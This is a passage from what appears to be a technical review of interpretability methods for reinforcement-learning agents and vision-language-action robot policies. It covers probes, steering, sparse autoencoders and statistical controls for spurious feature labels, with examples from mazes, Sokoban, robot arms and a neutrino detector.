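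Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the conclusions people draw from saliency maps, which are attribution maps over the pixels of a screen. In the Atari game Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a map may highlight the area around a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent aims for gaps. When the researchers rearranged the bricks, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't confirm them.

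Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closer to editing a goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their agent had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Each channel of its convolutional network is a kind of map of the maze, and eleven channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers could often send the agent to a different place by raising the activation there on these maps, without changing the maze. They had only partial control because the network stored the goal redundantly.

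In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans rather than goals. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the agent would later step onto it and in which direction it would push a box off it. The probes revealed whole routes before the agent took them, and the agent refined these routes when it had extra time to compute. Adding the vectors learned by the probes to the activations at chosen squares made the agent follow a different route, which is much stronger evidence that the agent uses these plans than accurate probe predictions are.

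*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies SAEs to a transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. There are two possible rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both, so one move is enough to reveal the rule. The agent often tries one rule first and switches if the game rejects its move. It reads shapes, colours, coordinates and past results as tokens, so none of its input is continuous.

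Some latents matched this strategy. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, which worked about half the time, as expected of a guess between two rules. The researchers also selected latents with at least 80% precision for a concept, meaning that the concept was present in at least that share of the cases where the latent was active. Whenever the agent chose a given bucket, at least one of that bucket's latents was active. But when any of them was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because the false positives of many latents add up.

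The SAE was also trained to predict the agent's action, which makes latents for buckets less surprising. Tan and colleagues worked with saved activations, so they could not test whether the agent would stop guessing with the first latent switched off. A walking controller that reads only joint angles and velocities would be harder to study this way, because it has no shapes or buckets to score latents against.

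### Steering with words that a robot policy no longer writes

VLAs offer a tool for interpreting features that most game-playing agents lack, because they start out as models that read and write text. Some of them, such as OpenVLA and π0-FAST (a relative of π0.5), produce actions through the same output layer they used for text. They reassign a few rarely used tokens to actions, so the layer still has its columns for ordinary words.

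Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used these columns to name neurons. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer computes

FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + f₃(x)w₃ + …

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of neuron i on the input x, and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Applying the output layer to wᵢ shows which tokens the neuron favours. For one neuron in π0, these include "tough", "strength" and "strongest". Vectors with related top tokens were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, its underlying vision-language model. Training on robot data had therefore preserved much of the vocabulary's structure, although the policy only outputs actions.

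To test whether neurons that favour "slow" or "fast" affect speed, Häon and colleagues held groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA at a fixed strength while it performed the ten long tasks of LIBERO. The robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" groups than with "slow" ones. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the difference was apparently reversed in at least one setting. In a second test, "up" groups from the later half of the network moved the hand by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.007 for groups from the earlier half. But these figures are for the y axis, and other researchers treat z as vertical in LIBERO, so it is unclear whether the hand moved up.

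They also fine-tuned π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm, using demonstrations that varied in height and speed, with instructions that mentioned neither. They then set groups of six neurons to a strength of 10, one group at a time, and compared ten runs per condition. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest movements, while the "high", "fast" and random groups hardly differed from the unedited policy. Adding the words to the prompt had a weaker effect.

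The evidence for speed is weaker than the evidence for height. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unedited commands, and the researchers computed what the edited policy would have done at each step, so the test didn't show whether the robot could finish the task slowly. Three of the six neurons in the "slow" group were more strongly associated with "safe" than with "slow", so the group's name is partly a guess.

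### Linear observers and controllers

An alternative is to choose a quantity first and fit a direction to it. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows the terms "observable" and "controllable" from control theory. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function can read it from the activations on every input, and controllable if a single rule for editing the activations can bring it into a desired range. A feature can be observable without being controllable, and vice versa.

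Their observer is a linear probe on x, the average activation over all tokens. It reads the feature as ξ̂ = W·x + b. If the reading is above an upper limit ξ_max, the controller adds

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

to the activation of every token. This is the smallest edit that brings the reading down to the limit. Suppose W = (3, 4), b = 0 and the average activation is (0.05, 0.05). The reading is 0.35. For a limit of 0.10, the edit is −0.25 · (3, 4)/25 = (−0.03, −0.04), and the new average of (0.02, 0.01) reads exactly 0.10. If the reading is already within the limit, the controller does nothing. A fixed steering vector would shift every activation by the same amount, whether or not it needed correcting.

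The formula guarantees the reading but not the agent's behaviour. It also applies the same edit to every token, which preserves the differences between them. This may be why averaging does no obvious harm here, even though inserting averaged SAE reconstructions disabled π0.5.

Across four policies, observers recovered the hand's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with an R² between 0.53 and 0.99. They predicted the upcoming action less accurately. These are the best scores over all layers. Some of the policies receive the robot's state as an input, so their high scores mostly show that the network kept that information. OpenVLA is the more interesting case because it receives only a camera image and an instruction.

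In closed-loop tests on π0.5, the researchers first tried to limit how high the robot lifted an object. Prompting had no meaningful effect. Sampling up to 100 candidate movements and picking one within the limit worked less than 10% of the time. The controller did far better and kept task success high, but so did clipping the commanded motion, so keeping a hand below a certain height doesn't require a hidden feature.

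Features are more useful for choices that are hard to express as limits on motion. This table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted. The bottle task had 100 runs, and the other tasks, which used a real arm, had 50 each. "Value vectors" is the method of Häon and colleagues.

| Desired behaviour | Untouched policy | Prompting | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
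| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Take a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller performs best in every row, but it has an advantage over the value vectors because its observers learn from labelled runs, while the value vectors need no robot data. For the object choices, success means that the robot handled the chosen object. The researchers did not check whether it completed the blender or oven task. A random direction of the same size would have been a useful control. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety, and a quarter of the mug grasps still put a finger in the coffee.

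### General and memorised latents

Unlike observers, SAEs don't need labels, so they can find features that nobody thought to label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and asked whether the latents represent reusable skills or particular recordings. They call a latent general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many episodes. A memorised latent is specific to one episode, scene or narrow variant of a task, and often stays active for most of the episode.

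To sort thousands of latents, they compute four numbers for each:

- Coverage c is the share of episodes in which the latent is active at least once.
- Onset count o is how often it switches on in an episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- Magnitude a is its peak strength, averaged over the same episodes.
- Run length ℓ is how long it stays active each time, as a share of the episode.

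A logistic regression combines them:

P(general) = σ(β₀ + β₁o + β₂c + β₃a + β₄ℓ)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers labelled 30 latents by hand for each dataset, half of them general, and left out ambiguous ones. They fitted one formula for LIBERO and one for DROID, the larger and more varied dataset:

| Dataset | β₀ | Onset count | Coverage | Magnitude | Run length |
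|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | −4.20 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| DROID | −1.78 | 0.74 | 2.36 | 0.35 | −1.04 |

An average of 97.4% of latents across four layers of π0.5's vision-language part counted as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, compared with 89.2% after fine-tuning on DROID. For OpenVLA on part of LIBERO, the share was 99.6%. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse datasets produce more general features, as Hilton and colleagues would have predicted.

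The comparison between datasets is less reliable because each has its own formula for the probability that a latent is general. If the made-up "holding" latent switched on once in every episode, with a strength of 1, and stayed on for 15 of 40 steps, the LIBERO formula would give it a 47% probability of being general and count it as memorised. The DROID formula would give it 78% and count it as general. Some of the gap between 97.4% and 89.2% may come from this difference in formulas.

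The example also shows that the LIBERO formula favours latents that switch on repeatedly. A latent for finishing a task can be general and still switch on only once. Swann and colleagues found one that barely qualified as general, with a probability of 58%. They acknowledge that general latents tied to the start or end of an episode don't fit the two categories well. So the shares don't measure how much of a policy consists of memory.

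In a sample of 120 latents, Swann and colleagues could match 95 to a recognisable event or visual state, including many specific to one scene. They add on their project page that they trained SAEs with several seeds and checked that common latents reappeared.

They then steered two general latents on three LIBERO tasks each, by adding the latent's direction to every token from the tenth time step on. One latent is normally active when the hand is above an object and about to grasp it. Amplifying it made the robot go to the object and hover over it without picking it up. The other is active while the robot carries an object, and becomes stronger near the destination. Amplifying this latent made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way.

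Both effects match what we would expect from the latents' normal activity, and the movements stayed purposeful. But these are example trajectories for two hand-picked latents. The researchers report that steering many other latents with equally clear meanings had little or unpredictable effect, so a clear meaning is a poor guide to whether steering will work.

Swann and colleagues also tracked the four measures during fine-tuning on DROID. Coverage fell and run length rose with more training, which suggests increasing memorisation. Knowledge insulation, a training method that protects the vision-language part from being overwritten, appeared to reverse this, but the differences were small. The median probability of being general was 0.206 with insulation and between 0.179 and 0.190 without it.

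*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) further divides the general latents into reactive ones, which describe the present, and predictive ones, which carry information about the future. It compares ordinary VLAs with world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The clearest predictive latents appeared in models that predict future images before choosing an action.

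Two of the three measures of prediction that Mai and colleagues used may partly reward persistence. One is the probability that an active latent will still be active some steps later, which is 1 for a latent that never switches off. The other compares the latent's direction with future activations and keeps the best match, so a latent for an unchanging background could also score well. The third measure, how well a latent's strength predicts upcoming actions, is less affected by this problem. They also found that policies with similar success rates can behave very differently. Cosmos Policy and π0.5 succeeded in 98.0% and 96.6% of LIBERO episodes, but π0.5 displaced the wrong objects almost twenty times as far.

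### Replaying one task's activations during another

Steering one latent can't easily show whether a policy represents an object or the place where the object usually is. Grant and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by transplanting whole activations. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully performed one task, then ran the policy in a different scene with a different instruction and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two layers of the action expert at all 50 action positions.

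They scored the result by comparing directions of movement. If a is the action under injection, and a_source and a_target are the actions from normal runs of the two tasks, the score is

Δ = cos(a, a_source) − cos(a, a_target)

A positive Δ means that the injected movement resembles the source task more. The main results give the override rate, which is the share of cases with a positive Δ after excluding ties (Δ between −0.05 and 0.05). The researchers also report rates that include ties.

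| Policy | Episodes | Success at target task | Override, without ties | Override, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

Ties made up 60% of X-VLA's steps, so the 99.8% describes only the remaining 40%. GR00T had few ties, and most of its drop comes from a change of measure, because the last figure compares the velocity of the hand instead of the commanded action. By hand velocity, X-VLA's rate with ties is 52.8%. SmolVLA also isn't directly comparable, because the researchers could overwrite only part of what each of its layers passes on. Injection reliably stopped all five policies from doing the target task, but it clearly produced the source movement only in π0.5 and, mostly, in OpenVLA-OFT.

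Controls on π0.5 show that the content of the activations matters. Random directions of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, about chance level. When recorded activations were mixed with current ones, the effect grew with the recorded share. At a quarter, 4 of 35 episodes followed the source task, and at half, 34 did. The order of the recording mattered less. Shuffling its time steps lowered the override rate from 100% to 87.0% in one test, so a high override rate doesn't require the robot to reproduce the source movement step by step.

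The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 that normally succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When the researchers gave the toy instruction but injected activations from the block task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they gave the block instruction but injected activations from the toy task, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. The arm never did the task it hadn't been told to do in 49 trials without injection, and did so in 1 of 48 trials with random directions injected.

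Grant and colleagues then moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, usually on nothing. When two blocks had traded places, it stacked them in the wrong order. The researchers conclude that the policy runs a motor program that is tied to workspace coordinates and doesn't adjust to the visible scene.

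The 50 out of 50 result is much weaker evidence for this than it seems. After the last layer of the action expert, the network only converts activations into commands and has no further access to the images. π0.5 also starts each action chunk from random noise, and on the real arm the researchers reused the noise from the recording. In simulation, combining injection with the reused noise reproduced the recorded action exactly. The experiment was therefore close to playing back recorded commands, which would miss a displaced object however the policy had originally found it. Without injection and with the source instruction, the same policy reached the displaced object.

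The experiment shows that by the last two layers, π0.5 has turned its goal into a particular movement, and no reference to an object remains for later steps to resolve. Overwriting only an early layer would be more informative, because the action expert takes input from the vision-language part at every layer and the remaining layers could correct the reach. If the arm still went to the old position, that would be evidence of a program tied to coordinates.

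Tests that need no access to activations give better evidence that fine-tuned policies depend on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite the benchmark *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), in which changing objects' positions reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own runs of one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one set but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the two neighbouring sets.

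### When an object never moves

These failures point to a problem for every method of finding features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* offers a convenient way to state it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the robot and its surroundings by a physical state x, which the policy can't observe directly, and calls any number ψ(x) that depends on this state a quantity of interest. Consider two such quantities:

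ψ₁(x) = distance from the hand to the soup can

ψ₂(x) = distance from the hand to the spot where the can stood in the demonstrations

If the can stood on that spot in every recording, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are equal throughout the data. A probe for one is also a probe for the other, with the same weights and R², and an SAE latent that tracks one tracks both. Steering can't distinguish them either while the can stays there, because edits towards "soup can" and "that spot" send the arm to the same place. The two quantities differ only after someone moves the can.

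An "object" feature may therefore be a location feature when the object always appears in the same location. The maze agent is a mild example, since the cheese and the corner coincided in training and the agent later pursued both. Grant and colleagues also cite Li (2026), which found that π0 maps object names to the places where the objects stood in the demonstrations.

The same doubt applies to some of the steering results. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their observers to 50 runs of the task they wanted to control. If the banana usually lay on one side and the fork on the other, the observer could have learned the side rather than the object, and the robot would still have chosen the banana every time. The evidence is stronger for the latent for carrying objects, which was active in over 99% of LIBERO episodes. Those episodes had many different destinations, so a single fixed location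 is unlikely to explain its activity.

### Choosing actions by an SAE feature

If a latent is active when a task goes well, one might use it as a reward and pick the actions that activate it most. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports an attempt at this with Octo, a robot policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target.

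The SAE's latents reflected the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The method sampled several action chunks and executed the one with the highest reward, calculated from the latents. The chosen chunks had much higher rewards than random ones, but the robot did not succeed more often. On four seeds, which set the starting conditions, the original policy succeeded four times, and the researchers' own version of its sampling procedure succeeded three times. Choosing chunks by SAE reward succeeded once, as did choosing them at random or by random latents.

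With only four seeds, even the difference between four successes and one would arise by chance about one time in seven, according to Fisher's exact test. The original policy also succeeded on every seed, so its success rate could not be improved. Since random choices did equally badly, the harm may come from the way the method switches between chunks rather than from the latents. The result does show that increasing a latent associated with success does not necessarily make the robot better at the task, even when the latent is easy to increase. To find out whether such rewards can ever help, researchers would need many more seeds, and tasks at which Octo sometimes fails.

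## Tests of a feature that need no vocabulary

Calling a latent "valid" is too vague, because a latent can pass one test and fail another, as in the Octo experiment. Researchers who use the word may be making any of five claims. The tests for these claims need no vocabulary, as long as a sensor, simulator or data generator supplies the variable.

| Claim about a latent | Test | What a pass leaves open |
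|---|---|---|
| It tracks a stated variable | Score it on episodes that played no part in choosing it | It may track something that usually accompanies the variable |
| It tracks the variable and not a correlate | Compare cases that are alike in everything else, or change only the variable | There may be a correlate that nobody measured |
| It recurs in another dictionary | Train again with other seeds and sizes, and repeat the first two tests on the closest latent | All the dictionaries may share a bias |
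| It arises from training | Run the same procedure on an untrained network, and with a random dictionary | The trained network may not use it |
| It changes the output as predicted | Remove or alter it, and compare with edits to similar latents | The effect may be limited to one output, or come from an unnatural activation |

A latent passing one test is little evidence that it will pass the others. A latent for the elbow angle could pass the first three tests in an untrained network, because random weights still preserve information about the angle. A latent can also reliably change a robot's movements without tracking any variable on the researchers' list.

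### Ten thousand time steps, a hundred samples

The first test correlates every latent with the variable and keeps the best match. With smooth data, this produces convincing matches for latents that have nothing to do with the variable.

Suppose a walking robot's log has 10,000 time steps, and both the slope of the ground and the strength of a latent change slowly. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, cite a formula from 1935 for the number of independent samples that two such series are worth if they are unrelated:

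N_eff = N · (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between neighbouring values within each series. If both are 0.99, N_eff is 10,000 · 0.0199/1.9801, or about 100. Recording twice as often doubles N but raises both correlations to about 0.995, so N_eff stays at about 100.

The standard error of a correlation is roughly 1/√100 = 0.1, not the 0.01 that 10,000 independent samples would give. Suppose the researcher searches 8,192 latents, the number in the Chronos dictionaries, and none is related to the slope. The strongest of that many chance correlations will be about four standard errors from zero, so the best latent will have a correlation of about 0.4 with the slope, positive or negative. A researcher who treated the 10,000 samples as independent would think this correlation was 40 standard errors from zero. Real latents partly duplicate each other, which reduces the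 effective number of attempts, but even 100 independent latents would give a best correlation of about 0.27.

Neuroscientists call these nonsense correlations and have often encountered them. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action, although chance should have produced less than 10%. It also classified 42% of simulated neurons that did represent such a value, so it could not tell the two groups apart. A stricter test found no such neurons in real recordings where earlier work had identified them. Afyouni and colleagues correlated activity in a brain region in one person with activity in 114 regions in another. About six correlations should have been significant by chance, but a naive analysis found 40. After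 their correction for autocorrelation, three remained.

### Splitting, swapping and shifting

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on some episodes and test it on others. A chance correlation won't carry over to new episodes, and because the second test covers only one latent, its threshold needs no correction for the search. If each half of the log has an effective sample size of 50, a correlation of about 0.28 in the second half is significant at the 5% level. The alternative is to test all 8,192 latents on the full log and divide the 5% threshold by 8,192 (the Bonferroni correction), which requires a correlation of roughly 0.45. However, splitting the log can miss a real feature. Chance alone produces a best correlation above 0.5 in the first half, so a useless latent would probably be chosen over one with a true correlation of 0.3.

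Researchers can also test a feature by swapping whole episodes. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* sums the correlations between neural activity and behaviour from the same session, then compares this sum with those from 1,000 versions that pair the activity of one session with the behaviour of another. The test doesn't assume that time steps are independent. Robot episodes tend to follow the same course of reaching, grasping and carrying, so a latent that only tracks elapsed time will correlate with the hand's height in swapped episodes too, and will correctly fail the test.

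In a simulator, the experimenter often generates the variable at random, so one could draw a thousand terrains that the robot never walked on and check whether the latent fits the real terrain better than those. Harris (2020) reports in *nonsense correlations in neuroscience* that this method and one that uses several recordings under the same conditions worked best on simulated drifting signals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses this method, with generated sessions, for the side on which a stimulus appears. But Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, point out that simple randomisation fails when the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions, as they normally do in a closed loop. For example, a robot that slows down on stairs reaches the next stair later, so the terrain under its feet depends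 partly on its own behaviour. The paper describes conditional randomisation tests for such cases.

For one long recording, the usual control is to move one series in time. Shuffling the time steps would be wrong because it destroys the smoothness, and shuffled series then correlate far too weakly. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, cut r steps from both ends of one series, slide the other by every amount from −r to r, and count the positions B at which the correlation is at least as high as without a shift. The original position counts as one of them. The result is

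u = B/(r + 1)

and a value of 0.05 or less is significant. Dividing by the number of positions, 2r + 1, would seem more natural, but neighbouring shifts give nearly the same series. Yuan and Shou prove that r + 1 keeps false positives at the stated rate if the series that moves is stationary, which means that its probability distribution doesn't change over time. A long, steady walk comes close to this, while a single grasp, with its beginning and end, does not.

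A Bonferroni correction is impractical with this test. The smallest possible u is 1/(r + 1), so correcting for 8,192 latents would require an r of 163,839, and a log of 10,000 steps is too short for that. It is better to use the highest correlation among all latents as the test statistic and recompute it at every shift. The test then accounts for the search across latents, and Yuan and Shou's procedure works with any statistic.

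Researchers can check any remedy on data without a signal. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* does this with simulated neurons that have about the same autocorrelation as the real ones. For a robot, one could run artificial latents through the whole labelling procedure and count how many receive a label.

### Random networks

A latent can pass all these tests without reflecting anything the network learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, and they measured how well the explanations identified the words that activate a latent. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest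 model, but the trained network scored higher on the smallest. Scores fell to chance only when they replaced every word's input vector with fresh noise at each occurrence.

A short derivation makes this less surprising. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero feature strengths and D holds their directions. A layer with weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse list with new directions. Random weights therefore preserve sparse structure that was already in the input, at least in a linear layer. An SAE can recover this structure and find latents for particular words.

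Heap and colleagues found a difference between latents in trained and random networks that the scores did not capture. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract features, but stayed low in random networks because most latents there responded to one word or a few.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the procedure that generates the explanations. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest language is a special case because its words are both rare and meaningful. Joint angles are present at every time step, so a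 robot's state may be more like chess in this respect. Even so, a latent that tracks the elbow in a trained policy is interesting only if the untrained policy has no latent that tracks it equally well.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE tested explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK type recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so an SAE trained on a robot's activations could easily miss the features that represent rare failures.

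They then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the weights at random values. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can, for example, change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there.

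| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random ones | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanations of latents scored 0.90 when the SAE was fully trained and 0.88 when its directions were kept near random ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not a rejection of SAEs.

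That conclusion is sound, but their statement that the baselines "match" trained SAEs goes too far. No single baseline comes close on every measure. Across the two models they studied, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

The most successful baseline was also only partly random, because its directions could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction w. If f is a true feature perpendicular to w, then 0.8w + 0.6f meets this condition and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. The encoder could also learn when each latent should be active, which is what the explanation score measures. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

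For images, the researchers compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at example pictures. Some trained latents at two of the four layers had clearer meanings, while many at the other two were ambiguous. This is weak evidence, but the baselines are easy to apply to a robot policy. If a random dictionary of the same size contains a latent that follows the gripper as well as a trained latent does, the match reflects the size of the dictionary more than the policy.

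### Does the latent respond to new examples?

The examples that activate a latent most strongly can't show which relevant examples fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and measured what share of the new passages also activated the latent. This share is the latent's sensitivity.

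One test used an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with very good explanation scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People who didn't know where the passages came from judged 62 that had failed to activate a latent. They found 79% indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves, so bad passages don't seem to be the reason for the failures.

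About 6% of well-explained latents had low sensitivity, but this share may not hold for the whole dictionary, because the researchers excluded rare latents and those that depend on a long context, which removed 79% of the sample. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became larger. One known cause is that a specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics does not activate on algebra because another latent already covers it. Similarly, a robot's "gripper closed" latent could fail to activate when the gripper is closed on the left if the dictionary also has a latent for "gripper closed on the left".

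Sensitivity is easier to apply to sensor data than most measures from language models, because a simulator can produce new grasps and record which ones succeeded. It is harder to define what counts as a similar example, and a latent can have low sensitivity because its name is too broad. For example, a latent that responds to every wrist angle between 90 and 135 degrees has a sensitivity of 1 under the name "wrist between 90 and 135 degrees", but only 0.125 under the name "wrist angle", because that range is an eighth of the full circle.

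### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Scores also need testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far two single runs must differ before the difference reflects more than random variation. For probing with one latent, this threshold was 0.035 with the original 5 datasets and 0.004 with a newer version that uses 113. For one setting of a test called targeted probe perturbation, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

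At some settings, scores on two of the tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin recommends against using either test. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs with three training seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures separated them reliably, and 4 of those measured reconstruction.

The probing scores of the fully trained SAE and the SAE with fixed random directions differ by 0.029, and the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds. A test this noisy can miss a real advantage from training, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that training added nothing.

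Chanin's way of checking tests will transfer to a force sensor, although the individual tests won't because they rely on professions, languages and cities. Researchers can score the same dictionary more than once, confirm that the score rises during training, and try the test on artificial data with known features. The gain from using 113 datasets instead of 5 also suggests scoring robot dictionaries on many physical quantities.

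### A neutrino telescope

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) carried out most of the five tests in one study, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. The data come from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records faint flashes of light from particle collisions. Each event is a set of light pulses. The time and brightness of a pulse are continuous, while the sensor that recorded it comes from a fixed list. An "auxiliary" label marks pulses without a matching signal from a neighbouring sensor, which are more often noise.

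The network, PolarBERT, condenses each event into 256 numbers, and a small output network, the direction head, uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these vectors. They divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, choosing latents, confirming them and intervening on them. Because the events are separate, the problem posed by smooth time series does not arise here.

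To rule out correlates, they compared clean events with auxiliary-dominated ones that had similar pulse counts, total brightness and direction. This eliminated most candidates. Among the strongest activations of latent 946, clean events were 15 times as common as usual, and anyone who looked only at those examples would have called it a latent for clean events. On matched events its AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. These are the results for the two main latents that survived:

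| | Bright, clean events | Auxiliary-dominated events |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new events | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Lowest AUROC after matching | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries in which a counterpart passed | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Removal: change in direction error | +0.03° | 0.00° |
| Removal: change in predicted log error | +0.31 | −0.06 |

The latents also responded correctly to altered events. Adding auxiliary pulses strengthened the auxiliary latent and weakened the latent for clean events.

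Yet the direction head hardly used either latent. Removing the bright-clean latent changed the average error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing an unrelated latent that was active equally often. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain this, because inserting an unedited reconstruction moved the predicted direction by only 0.65 degrees, compared with 56 degrees for inserting an average activation. The researchers report that the predictions themselves also stayed essentially the same, which matters because changes towards and away from the true direction could partly cancel in the average error.

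They then trained a second output network on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the direction error would be. The bright-clean latent mattered for this uncertainty head in all four dictionaries. The rise of 0.31 in the table multiplies one plus the predicted error in degrees by 1.36, so a prediction of 10 degrees becomes 14. Whether a network "uses" a feature therefore depends on which output is tested. Likewise, a latent for slippery ground might have no effect on a robot policy's next step but still affect a fall detector trained on the same activations.

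PolarBERT had to estimate total brightness during pretraining, so the vector unsurprisingly encodes it, and the researchers treat the uncertainty head as a positive control. The protocol also lacks an untrained network, which would show how much of the bright-clean latent comes from training. The SAE was also not necessary for good predictions. With the SAE, the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error had a median error of 3.2 degrees, against 20.2 when selecting by brightness, but a linear probe on the raw vector reached 3.4.

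A missing latent is also weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a property. The final layer had no latent for an event's depth in the ice, but a dictionary at layer 2 had one with an AUROC of 0.986.

### Ranking latents by enstrophy

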